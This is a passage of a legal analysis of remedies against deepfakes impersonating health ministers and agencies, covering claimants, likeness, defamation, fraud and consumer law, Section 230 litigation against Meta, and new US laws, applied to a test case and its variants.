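The platforms could help fill that gap because they know which accounts they showed each advertisement to. When Meta removes an advertisement featuring a fake minister partway through a campaign, some people in the target audience have seen it and others have not, largely by chance. Independent researchers could survey both groups about the health ministry and, with consent, compare their prescription records. That would measure the effect of a fake that actually circulated on the people its seller targeted, without showing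 it to them again.

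## Who can bring a claim, and against whom?

Few countries have a law specifically against faking a health authority, so claimants rely on older laws that protect a person's likeness, consumers or patients. A single video can fall under several of them. CMS's *Deepfake 'doctors'* (2026), a law firm's note on the fakes of David Taylor-Robinson, lists privacy, false endorsement, defamation, consumer protection and advertising rules. Which of these will succeed depends on who is complaining, whom they can find and what the fake shows.

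### The test case and three variants

The test case is a paid social media advertisement, placed from abroad, in which a deepfake of a serving health minister recommends an unapproved blood-pressure pill. The minister did not consent, the advertisement is not labelled as AI-generated, and some viewers have bought the pill.

Each variant changes one important fact:

- **Left office:** the person in the video stopped being health minister two years ago.
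- **Logo only:** the advertisement shows nobody, just the ministry's logo and the words "ministry approved".
- **Vaccine warning:** the fake minister says that a childhood vaccine has killed patients, and the video sells nothing.

### Claimants and targets

The official, the agency, the deceived buyer, regulators and prosecutors may be able to take action. They could act against the video's maker, the seller, an affiliate who posts the video for commission, the platform or the supplier of the AI tool. One person may have several of these roles, since some sellers make their own videos.

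The people most to blame are often the hardest to find. *From Incidents to Insights*, a 2025 analysis of reported AI harms, found that deepfakes were involved in 80% of the incidents where neither the AI system's developer nor its user was known. *Dr Devi Prasad Shetty & Anr vs Medicine Me & Ors* (2026), a Delhi High Court case brought by a well-known Indian heart surgeon, lists Facebook pages as defendants and gives the first one's address as "N/A". Courts in some countries can order a platform to disclose who posted something, but this may produce only a false name in another country. Claimants therefore often turn to the platform, which has a known address and money.

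The table shows each claimant's main legal route against each target. The agency's row assumes that the fake uses the agency's logo or footage.

| Claimant | Maker | Seller | Affiliate | Platform | AI tool supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Likeness, defamation, data protection | Likeness, false endorsement | Likeness, defamation | Notice and takedown; likeness or defamation if hosting protection fails | Likeness or data protection, largely untested |
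| Agency | Trade mark, copyright | Trade mark, false endorsement | Trade mark, copyright | Notice and takedown; a suit for the public in some countries | Trade mark or copyright, largely untested |
| Buyer | Civil fraud | Refund, civil fraud, injury | Civil fraud, consumer law | Consumer law or negligence if hosting protection fails | Negligence, largely untested |
| Regulator | Advertising and data protection law | Medicines and consumer law | Advertising law | Platform duties, advertising law | AI safety and labelling rules, where they exist |
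| Prosecutor | Fraud, impersonation | Fraud, illegal sale of medicines | Fraud, if the affiliate knew | Rarely criminal; a civil suit for the public in some countries | Only if the supplier knowingly helped |

### Claims that belong to the person shown

A likeness right is a person's legal control over the use of their face, voice or name. The claimant usually must show that viewers can recognise them and that the defendant used their likeness without consent. The court then considers exceptions, such as news reporting and satire. In many countries the claimant does not have to prove that the message was false or caused damage. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026), a work of moral philosophy, similarly argues that a deepfake can wrong the person it shows without harming them.

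The minister in the test case has a good likeness claim. So does the former minister, because the right belongs to the person rather than the office. The vaccine warning is harder to challenge where the likeness right covers only commercial uses.

Data protection law treats a recognisable face or voice as personal data, which nobody may process without a legal basis. For a deepfake, that basis will usually be the consent of the person shown. The person can demand erasure, and a regulator can impose a fine. According to DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026), which compares European and Chinese rules, the creator will normally be responsible, while a platform's responsibility depends on its role. Buyers may also have a data protection claim if the order form collected their personal details by deception.

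Defamation requires a false statement that damages an identifiable person's reputation and is published to someone else. English law also requires proof of serious harm. A minister impersonated to promote an unapproved pill could argue that the fake made them look corrupt or incompetent. A voice clone of a chief medical officer giving sound advice about flu vaccines would probably defame nobody, although it could still infringe a likeness right.

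### Claims about selling

False endorsement means misleading customers into thinking that someone backs a product. English law handles it through "passing off", which protects a business's goodwill, the reputation that attracts its customers. The claimant must show goodwill, a misrepresentation and resulting damage. According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, the person must also have a previous reputation for endorsing products. A footballer with sponsors could meet this requirement, but a health minister who has properly refused every sponsor may have no claim.

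Consumer law prohibits traders from making misleading claims that are likely to influence a purchase. Medicines law is often simpler to apply, because most countries forbid anyone to advertise a medicine that the regulator has not approved. The advertisement in the test case would therefore be illegal even if the minister had really recorded it, so the regulator only has to check the pill against its register and need not prove that the video is a deepfake. The same reasoning covers the variants in which the minister has left office or only a logo is used, but not the vaccine warning, which promotes no product.

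### Fraud and impersonating an official

Criminal fraud generally requires a dishonest false statement made to gain something or cause a loss. In England, prosecutors do not need to prove a completed sale, because intending to expose someone to a risk of loss is enough. A buyer who sues for fraud usually has to show that they relied on the lie and lost money.

The maker of the fake vaccine warning may have no financial motive. *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?* (Bosher, 2026) describes a British offence that could apply, that of sending information one knows to be false with the intention of causing non-trivial psychological or physical harm. A maker who sincerely believes that the vaccine kills does not know that the medical claim is false, but does know that the minister never made it. A prosecutor would do better to build the case on the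 false attribution, and would still have to prove the intention to harm.

Laws against impersonating an official typically punish someone who pretends to hold a public office and acts in that role. They fit someone posing as a police officer better than an advertiser who makes a video of a minister without claiming to be the minister. Whether they cover a deepfake depends on their wording. Some newer rules prohibit false claims of government backing, which would also cover an ad that uses only an official logo. A deepfake of a former minister would fall outside most such rules unless it implied that the person was still in office or spoke for the ministry.

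### Hosting protection, and notice and takedown

Platforms usually respond to lawsuits by invoking hosting protection, a rule that shields them from liability for what users post. Without it, a company carrying billions of posts might block anything contentious to avoid being sued.

In the United States, the shield generally holds even after a complaint. Honigman's *The Legal Issues Surrounding Deepfakes* notes that the shield does not cover intellectual property claims, and that courts disagree about whether likeness claims are intellectual property claims. In the European Union and many other places, a platform can lose its protection if it learns of illegal content and fails to act. Claimants in the test case can also argue that the platform did more than host the video, because it sold the space and delivered the advertisement to a chosen audience. Courts differ on how far they accept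 that argument.

Notice and takedown is the procedure by which a person reports unlawful content and the platform must decide whether to remove it. The minister's office would identify the advertisement, usually by its web address, and explain why it is illegal. Either side may be able to contest the platform's decision. The procedure costs far less than a lawsuit, but a notice usually covers only the items it lists, and the claimant depends on a company employee or an automated system to judge the law correctly.

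A claim against the supplier of the AI tool is less certain. Bosher found that English law has not settled whether developers are liable for what users make. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, uses an invented case in which a fan makes several fake recordings of an influencer pretending to have been kidnapped, one with a general-purpose AI tool and the others with traditional voice-cloning software. A stranger uses one to trick her husband out of $100,000 and disappears. The family sues the fan and the AI company, although the police cannot tell which recording the scammer played. A minister suing a toolmaker would likewise have to prove which tool made the video, unless it carried a visible mark such as the Veo logo on the Philippine lockdown videos.

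### What a successful claimant can get

Removal takes down a particular video. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a judge can grant a temporary one before trial. Prokerala's *Delhi HC directs takedown of AI-generated videos targeting former Union Minister Shervani* (2026) reports that a court in India gave Meta 36 hours to remove AI-generated videos of a former minister and allowed him to go back to Meta if anyone uploaded them again.

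Damages compensate a claimant for a loss, which a celebrity can measure by the fee an advertiser should have paid. A serving minister normally cannot sell endorsements and so has no such fee to claim. Spanish and Italian courts can award damages for moral harm, which does not depend on lost income. A claimant in Spain can also have the judgment published, which could do more for an official's reputation than a small payment.

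A buyer who wants a refund for a $50 jar is likely to get it faster if their bank reverses the card payment than if they go to court. A patient who had a stroke after switching from effective tablets to the product could claim far more from the seller, but would have to prove that the switch caused the stroke. Regulators' fines normally go to the state, and a seller can be imprisoned only after a criminal conviction. Both penalties are difficult to enforce against a seller in another country.

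### An agency has no face

When an impersonator uses only a ministry's logo, the ministry cannot rely on likeness rights or data protection law, because it has no face, voice or private life. In England and the United States, a government body cannot sue for defamation either. According to DLA Piper, even a company can obtain an injunction in Germany against a deepfake that damages its reputation by attributing statements to it. It is less clear how far a ministry could rely on that protection.

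An agency's best private claims may come from intellectual property. If it has registered its logo as a trade mark, it can object to the use of the logo in trade. If its staff filmed the press conference that the forger altered with a fake voice, the agency probably owns the copyright and can demand the removal of copies, although the minister in the footage usually cannot. The forger can avoid the agency's copyright claim by using a broadcaster's recording or generating the whole scene.

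Brazil's federal government took another route in April 2025, when its lawyers, the AGU, sued Meta's Brazilian company over 1,770 fraudulent advertisements. Many carried state symbols, and some used AI-altered images of politicians. Although the advertisements promised payments rather than medicines, the legal problem is the same. According to Secretaria de Comunicação Social's *AGU seeks legal action against Meta to curb social media scams* (2025), the AGU relies on consumer protection law and argues that even minimal checks would have caught the misuse of official symbols. On that legal basis, it did not need to show that the state has a likeness.

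For the vaccine warning, an agency can also invoke the platform's own rules. Acting for the health ministry, AGU (2025) sent Meta a notice about vaccine disinformation, citing breaches of both the law and Meta's terms of use. A platform can weaken this approach by rewriting its terms.

### Nobody is paid for lost trust

Suppose some parents ignore the ministry's real advice after the fake advertisement. The minister's damages would cover the minister's own injury, and the buyer's would cover the price of the pill. Neither would compensate the public for the ministry's lost credibility. That loss would also be hard to prove, because the evidence on trust is thin. The ministry could more easily document what it spent correcting the fake, if the law let it claim that cost.

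Some countries, including Brazil, allow a claim for harm to the public as a whole. On 25 November 2026, a judge in São Paulo ordered Google to pay R$2 million (about $350,000) in "collective moral damages" over YouTube channels with AI-generated doctors, aimed largely at older people. Two Brazilian institutes brought the claim, and no real doctor had to come forward as a victim of impersonation. The institutes had asked for R$100 million, which the judge called excessive (Toledo, 2026, *Google é multado em R$ 2 mi por canais com falsos médicos*). Google argued that it had acted lawfully, that it had promptly removed 46 channels and 11 videos at the government's request, and that continuous automated monitoring could violate freedom of expression.

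The court also ordered the removal of 14 channels, according to La Voz de Asturias' *Condenan a Google en Brasil por publicar vídeos de falsos médicos* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Brazil Orders Google to Pay $350,000 Over AI Fake Doctors on YouTube*, reports that the judge did not consider AI labels and turning off advertising sufficient. The money goes to a national fund for rights that the public holds in common, not to the health ministry, and Google can appeal. The ruling shows that a court can award money for public harm without identifying each victim, although the sum does not measure lost trust.

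Public claims can also cover falsehoods that aren't used to sell anything. In September 2026, a court in the Brazilian state of Maranhão ordered Google to pay R$5 million for failing to contain false health videos during the pandemic, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Google é condenado a pagar R$ 5 milhões por desinformação na pandemia* (2026). Brazilian prosecutors can bring such cases, and Ministério Público Federal (2026), the federal prosecution service, has used that power in a civil action against Facebook.

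### Why officials should have limited power over speech

Any power to remove impersonations of a minister could also help that minister silence critics. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) collected 409 laws, proposals and policies on false online information from around the world in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*. The number that covered public health rose from 12 in 2019 to 89 in 2025. Of the 409, 69 applied even to people who shared a falsehood by accident or through carelessness. Abbas and colleagues warn that governments have used the vague aim of protecting "public order" to suppress speech.

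Official health advice can also be wrong. In early 2020, a ministry that advised against wearing masks and had the power to delete "false" advice could have removed posts that recommended masks.

In India, a lawsuit over deepfakes led to an order that covered more than deepfakes. Nitin Gadkari, a serving minister, sued over AI-generated videos alleging that he and his family had profited from the government's policy on ethanol in petrol. He said in his suit that he did not seek to curb fair criticism, but the temporary order in his favour required Meta, X and Google to remove all "vile, abusive, obscene and defamatory" posts targeting him, according to The Pioneer's *Bombay HC Orders Takedown of AI Deepfakes Targeting Gadkari* (2026). He may also report similar fakes and AI-generated defamatory posts directly to the platforms in future. Abusive posts are not necessarily fabricated, and citizens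 need to be able to accuse ministers of profiting from their own policies. A platform that receives a minister's complaint under such an order has little reason to defend the person who posted.

A narrower power would answer much of this objection. The official would have to prove that the video attributes invented words or actions to them and that an ordinary viewer would think it was real. Nobody would have to rule on whether the vaccine claim was true, and critics could keep making it in their own names. A court or other independent body should decide disputed cases, because a dishonest official could call a genuine recording fake.

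Commercial fakes like the test case are the easiest to restrict. The drug regulator can also act against the pill seller without deciding anything about the minister's reputation. *Rethinking the Right of Publicity in Deepfake Age* notes that US courts have historically protected satire, parody and political commentary, which complicates likeness claims against such work. The vaccine warning needs the strongest safeguards because, without the false attribution, it is an argument about government policy, which people are generally free to make even when they are wrong.

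## What remedies does United States law offer?

The closest American equivalent of a health minister is the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who heads the federal health department (HHS). In the American version of the test case, the deepfake therefore shows a serving Secretary recommending the unapproved blood-pressure pill. Several federal laws already prohibit that advertisement, but for the most part only federal agencies can enforce them, and the seller is abroad. The Secretary and the buyers can sue the platform instead, but Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the American hosting protection, has defeated many suits over scam advertisements.

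### Posing as the government

The most direct remedy is the *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The rule took effect on 1 April 2024 and is Part 461 of Title 16 of the federal regulations. It prohibits falsely posing, directly or by implication, as a government body or one of its officers, and misrepresenting an affiliation with either, including an endorsement. The falsehood must be likely to affect what people buy or how they act towards goods or services.

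The prohibition on false endorsement suits deepfakes well. The advertisement plainly presents a recommendation that the Secretary never gave, although a seller could argue that showing a video of the Secretary is different from posing as the Secretary.

It is unclear whether the FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* protects foreign officials. Its codified definitions state that government "includes" federal, state, local and tribal governments. In legal drafting, "includes" usually introduces examples rather than a complete list. However, all four examples are American, and a court could reasonably conclude that the rule does not cover Jamaica's health ministry. The FTC might then try the part of the rule that covers businesses, defined as any entity that provides goods or services, including non-profits. The World Health Organization might fit that definition, though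 it would be a stretch for a ministry.

The impersonation rule's main benefit is that it lets the FTC recover money for consumers or seek civil penalties, which in 2025 could reach $53,088 per violation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency's usual route to court allowed it to stop a fraud but not to obtain refunds. Penalties under the rule require proof that the seller knew, or should have known, that the conduct was unlawful, but refunds do not. The FTC's *Petition for Rulemaking of Central Office of Reform and Efficiency* invites comments on a request to add a guilty-knowledge requirement to the rule. That change could help an affiliate who reposted a deepfake and claims to have believed it, but it would make little difference to the deepfake's maker, who always knows it is false.

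The FTC counted five cases in the rule's first year. The first defendants included student debt relief companies that had allegedly claimed links to the US Department of Education. They were in the United States, where a court could freeze their accounts. If an impersonator uses a disposable website in another country, the FTC can still ask a court to freeze any money American payment companies are holding for it, but there may be little to freeze.

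In February 2024 the FTC also proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply tools or services when they know, or have reason to know, that customers will use them to impersonate others. Two years later, the rule still covered only the impersonation of governments and businesses. It therefore does not cover a deepfake of a professor who holds no public office, or of an official who has openly left office.

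Another FTC rule, in effect since October 2024, partly fills that gap by prohibiting fake testimonials, including those attributed to a well-known person who never used the product. It covers personal stories like the one in the advertisement where Ayesha Verrall, New Zealand's former health minister, appeared to describe 15 years of high blood pressure. The rule applies less clearly to a fake Secretary who only calls the pill effective, because viewers may not assume that the Secretary takes it.

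### Criminal law and the health department's own penalty

Impersonating a federal officer is a crime under 18 U.S.C. 912, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offender must pretend to be a federal officer or employee and then either act as one or use the pretense to demand or obtain something of value. The statute covers someone who phones a hospital using a clone of the Secretary's voice and asks for a payment. It less clearly covers the advertiser in the test case, who only displays an AI-generated likeness of the Secretary. A prosecutor could argue that this is also pretense, but courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years, is a safer charge because it requires only a scheme to obtain money through significant falsehoods sent over interstate or international communications.

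A New Hampshire case suggests how a jury might react to an unusual impersonation charge. In January 2024, thousands of voters there received calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for disguising where they came from, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

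Section 912 covers only the impersonation of American officers. Section 915 covers the impersonation of foreign officials accredited to the United States, who are usually diplomats, not health ministers.

HHS can also act without a prosecutor. Under 42 U.S.C. 1320b-10, nobody may use the department's name, initials or emblem, or words such as "Medicare", in a way that could reasonably be read as conveying its approval. The law covers any "communication", whether or not it sells something, and a disclaimer in small print is not a defence. The penalty is up to $5,000 per violation, or $25,000 for a broadcast, before adjustment for inflation. Since 2015, each viewing of an electronic communication has counted as a separate violation, so an advertisement with 1,000 views could in theory lead to a $5 million penalty.

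Real penalties are much smaller. In 2005 a federal appeals court upheld a $554,196 penalty against United Seniors Association, an advocacy group, for mailing envelopes that resembled official Social Security mail. The penalty was one dollar per envelope. The law lists HHS and the agency that runs Medicare, but not the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which a forger might well choose to impersonate because they are better known for medical advice. HHS could argue that a CDC logo implies HHS approval, because the CDC is part of the department. Forging the seal of a federal agency is a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of five years.

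### The unapproved pill

The FDA can act against the seller without addressing the impersonation. Under federal law a product is a drug if its seller intends it to treat or prevent disease, whatever the label calls it, and nobody may ship a new drug without the FDA's approval. Sellers of dietary supplements may say that a capsule "supports healthy blood pressure", but not that it treats hypertension. The words the forger attributes to the Secretary are evidence of the seller's intent, so the fake endorsement can itself turn a legal supplement into an illegal, unapproved drug.

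The FDA usually starts with a warning letter. It can also ask a court for an injunction or to have stock seized, and it can refuse imports at the border, which is the most practical step when the pills arrive by post. A first offence is punishable by up to a year in prison without proof of intent, and by up to three years if the seller meant to defraud. Private individuals cannot enforce this law, so a buyer has to find the seller and sue under state consumer protection law.

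### What the Secretary can claim personally

Likeness rights in the United States are mostly a matter of state law. In California, a person can sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice or likeness in advertising without consent. They can recover their losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. People who have never sold an endorsement can still sue, so the rule that federal officials may not endorse products does not weaken the Secretary's claim. Since January 2026, California courts have also had express power to grant urgent orders in such cases, which normally give the defendant two business days to take the material down.

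Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) has applied since July 2024. It protects a person's voice against simulation as well as copying. It covers anyone who makes an unauthorised likeness or voice available to the public knowing that the person did not consent, and suppliers of software whose main purpose is to produce such imitations. The maker of a general video generator could argue that its product has many other uses.

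The federal Lanham Act, mainly a trademark statute, prohibits false suggestions that a person approves of someone's goods, but it is a poor fit for a serving official. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court required a claimant suing over false advertising under the same section to show injury to a commercial interest in reputation or sales. Lower courts have asked for a commercial interest in false endorsement cases too. In *Stayart v. Yahoo* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected a woman's claim over search results that linked her name to sexual products, because her charitable and genealogical work did not give her such an interest. A Secretary who obeys the ethics rules has no endorsements to lose, but a former official who gives paid speeches or advises drug companies does, so leaving office may strengthen this claim.

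Defamation is easier to prove in these cases than American law's reputation might suggest. Public officials must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This usually protects critics and journalists who make mistakes, but someone who fabricates a speech knows that the official never gave it. The Secretary would still have to show that appearing to recommend the pill was damaging.

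Copyright can help agencies elsewhere but is mostly unavailable to federal ones, because works that federal employees create as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States. Anyone may copy the department's own recording of a press conference. If the forger used footage from a television network, however, the network can send the platform a copyright notice, and the platform risks liability if it does nothing. Asking the network to complain may therefore be the quickest way to have the video removed.

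### Section 230 and the platforms

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. It covers paid advertisements as well as ordinary posts. It does not block federal prosecutions or protect a platform from liability for content it helped create. That last limit has become important because Meta now offers advertisers AI tools that write text and generate pictures.

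Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on two such cases on 24 March 2026. Both concerned advertisements on Meta's platforms that lured people into schemes to inflate the price of Chinese shares. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, financial advisers whose identities scammers had stolen sued for false endorsement and for breach of California and Florida likeness rights (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The scammers had uploaded finished fakes, which the advisers said Meta's algorithms had amplified. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had decided to use the advisers' likenesses.

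In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the false text and images. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230, writing that although the scammers had prompted the tool, "that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) notes that on one reading, Section 230 does not protect anything new that a generative model produces. Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it could not have known about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. Goldman finds this part superficial, since machines now do a great deal of screening and courts have barely considered what it means for a machine to "know" something.

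*Bouck* still failed in June. The claimants argued that Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares. This turned their suit into a securities case, and a 1998 federal law bars such cases under state law. The test case involves a pill, which is not a security, so this obstacle would not arise.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, reports that the advisers in *Suddeth*, whose faces the scammers used, have dropped their claims about the advertisements. They now say the impersonation took place only in encrypted WhatsApp groups, a concession that Meta calls "fatal". According to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*, the court found Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" at a hearing in August.

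The result in the test case could therefore depend on how the seller used Meta's software. If the seller uploaded a finished deepfake, the Secretary is in the same position as the Florida advisers. If Meta's tool added a caption such as "Recommended by America's top health official", the Secretary can argue that Meta helped write the false claim. Only Meta is likely to have the records that would settle this, and such records have been hard to get in the longest-running of these cases.

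Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements in which he appeared to promote cryptocurrency investments. In June 2024 another California judge, Casey Pitts, allowed his claims for negligence and misuse of his likeness to proceed because the parties disputed whether Meta's tools had contributed to the advertisements. Pitts dismissed the claims that Meta should have warned users and should hand over its profits, but allowed Forrest to rewrite both, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024).

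Forrest then asked for the data showing how the advertisements looked after Meta's tools had processed them. In August 2026 Pitts found that Meta had destroyed essential data or allowed its systems to erase it. He called this "gross negligence" but did not find that Meta had meant to harm Forrest's case, according to AFP. According to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026), Meta may not argue that Forrest needed its data to prove his case, and the judge will tell the jury to treat each missing record as an instance in which Meta's tools helped create the advertisement. Meta can still ask Pitts to throw out the case under Section 230, at a hearing expected by the end of 2026. The lesson for other claimants is to write to the platform early and demand that it keep its records. Meta's legal duty to preserve the data began in 2019,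 when Forrest's lawyers did so.

Buyers can also get around Section 230 by suing over the platform's own promises. Christopher Calise lost about $49 on a car-engine kit advertised on Facebook. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that Section 230 barred his other claims but not those based on contract, according to Midpage's summary, *Christopher Calise v. Meta Platforms*. Meta's terms said it would "take appropriate action" on harmful conduct it learned of, and its community standards said it removed fraudulent content. In September 2025, Judge Jeffrey White held that users could sue on those statements, and he refused to enforce Meta's disclaimer of liability.

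Goldman objects in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions* that the wording may only reserve Meta's right to act, and that a court deciding what was "appropriate" would second-guess the editorial choices that Section 230 protects. Judge Seeborg read similar language in *Bouck* as aspirational, so two judges in the same federal district disagree.

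The Ninth Circuit will now have to decide whether Meta's standards bind the company. MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads* describes Meta's argument that they bind only users. Dinzeo's *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims* (2026) reports that the users responded in July. Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the advocacy group filed in August with five consumer organisations, argues that an ordinary reader would understand Meta's words as a commitment. The appeal was still pending when the group filed. A victory for the users would help someone who bought the pill through Facebook, but the sums would be small unless thousands joined a class action. It would do little for the Secretary, whose injury does not involve a purchase. Meta could also rewrite its terms.

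### Where the claimant sues

People whose likeness a scammer used may also be able to get around Section 230 through its exception for intellectual property, but only in parts of the country. The Ninth Circuit reads the exception as covering only federal intellectual property law, which excludes state likeness rights. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled that the exception includes them in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a case brought by a television presenter whose photograph appeared in a Facebook advertisement for a dating service.

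Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued Meta in Delaware over advertisements that falsely showed him endorsing CBD, a cannabis extract sold as a remedy. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Huckabee Suit Against Meta Over Fake CBD Ads* reports that the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence but dismissed the likeness claim, because the Arkansas law applies only to a company that knowingly misuses someone's identity. This is the closest American case to the test case, with a well-known politician, a health product and a platform as defendant. The ruling suggests that a precise notice from the Secretary's office could help, because Meta could not easily claim ignorance if the advertisement kept running.

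Section 230 still protects platforms in other courts. In June, a federal judge in Baltimore threw out a suit over fraudulent property advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). But EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) describes an August ruling, in a case about harm to children, that platforms that lose must normally wait until the lower-court case is over to appeal. A claimant whose case survives the first motion can therefore demand documents and press the company to settle.

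Public bodies and consumer groups are also suing Meta. Santa Clara County, California, sued in May 2026, seeking penalties and repayment of victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026). The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and the Consumer Federation of America sued in Washington, DC, in April 2026. The federation accuses Meta of trying to extend Section 230 to paid advertisements that the company targets and helps to write. These claimants do not have to show whose face a scammer used, so one successful case could cover fake Secretaries, invented doctors and forged logos. Section 230 can still bar claims under state law, even when a government brings them.

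Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media, according to FTC figures in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. No other channel led to larger reported losses, and the total excludes unreported losses.

### New laws and proposals

The American Medical Association's principles on deepfakes, published in March 2026, are a request to legislators and have no legal force. The AMA wants a ban on deceptive use of a doctor's identity, and it wants consent to be specific to AI, separate from any employment contract and revocable. Advertisers would have to verify that consent before using a doctor in health marketing. Platforms would need fast removal procedures and would have to keep records of how the material was made and spread. A federal agency would investigate, seek penalties, order corrections and publish an annual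 report.

The proposal for preserved records would address the problem in Forrest's case. But the principles protect only physicians, so they would cover a Secretary or CDC director who is a doctor but not one who is a lawyer, even though viewers would give either one's recommendation the same official weight. The principles also do not protect an agency's logo.

Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has prohibited companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles, letters or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The state's licensing boards enforce it. The law fits a chatbot or avatar called "Dr" better than a deepfake of a real doctor, because the real doctor does hold a licence. Axios reported in 2026 that California was also debating a bill to ban doctor deepfakes explicitly. In Pennsylvania, the medical board used existing powers to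 demand that a company stop its chatbot from claiming a licence to practise. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose that a performer in an advertisement is synthetic, with a fine of $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Fines of this size are unlikely to deter a seller abroad who invents a doctor.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 but not yet enacted, would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. Platforms would have to remove an unauthorised replica after receiving a notice. The right would count as intellectual property, so Section 230 would not shield platforms from claims under it anywhere in the country. It would not require commercial use, so it could cover a fake that sells nothing, but there would be exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. The bill would be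 the most useful of the proposals for a Secretary, but it would not help a department whose logo a forger had copied.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force since May 2025, covers only intimate images published without consent, though it is sometimes described as a federal deepfake law. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not cover a non-intimate fake video of a health official selling pills, but it does show that Congress can impose a removal deadline on platforms.

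The White House has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. AB 489 and New York's disclosure rule are more exposed to a Justice Department challenge than older likeness laws, which apply whether or not the forger used AI.

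### The First Amendment

The First Amendment's protection of free speech hardly limits legal action against the test case. The Supreme Court has long held that the government may ban misleading commercial advertising, and fraud is not protected either.

The First Amendment protects noncommercial falsehoods more than commercial ones. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about receiving military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that the government may punish a statement merely because it is false. The lead opinion distinguished laws against impersonating federal officers, which it said protect the integrity of government. That distinction could support a narrow law against faking an official's statements, but not a law against false claims about vaccines.

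State laws against deepfakes must be narrow to survive a court challenge. After Christopher Kohls published a parody campaign video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then the vice-president, California passed one law restricting deceptive election deepfakes and another requiring large platforms to block or label them. Kohls and others sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge ruled that the first law violated the First Amendment and that Section 230 barred the second. A state law requiring platforms to remove fakes of health officials would face both objections.

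### Applying the law to the variants

The table takes the official to be American. "Left office" assumes that the advertisement does not pretend the person still holds the post.

| Law | Test case | Left office | Logo only | Vaccine warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC impersonation rule | Applies | Only if it implies government backing | Applies | Doubtful, since nothing is for sale |
| HHS names and emblems (42 U.S.C. 1320b-10) | Applies if the name or emblem appears | Applies if the name or emblem implies approval | Applies | Applies if the name or emblem appears |
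| Impersonating an officer (18 U.S.C. 912) | Arguable | No | Unlikely | Arguable |
| FDA rules on unapproved drugs | Apply | Apply | Apply | No product to act against |
| State likeness rights | Apply | Apply | No person to claim | Doubtful where the law covers only advertising |
| False endorsement (Lanham Act) | Weak without a commercial interest | Stronger if the person does paid work | HHS would have to claim, if anyone | No goods to endorse |

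The logo-only advertisement is in some ways the easiest for the government to challenge, because "approved by HHS" is false on its face and the government does not have to prove how the seller made the ad. A private person has the most difficulty challenging it, because it does not use any individual's identity.

The vaccine warning leaves the fewest options. The FTC could argue that the warning affects how parents act towards vaccines, which are goods, but it would be applying a trade rule to someone who isn't engaged in trade. Section 912 becomes more plausible if the fake Secretary announces an official act, such as withdrawing the vaccine, because the maker is then claiming the Secretary's authority as well as copying their likeness. The strongest option may be the department's power over its own name, because it covers all communications. HHS would have to limit its case to the false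 claim of authorship, and it would have more trouble persuading the public that the video was fake if its Secretary had publicly criticised vaccines.

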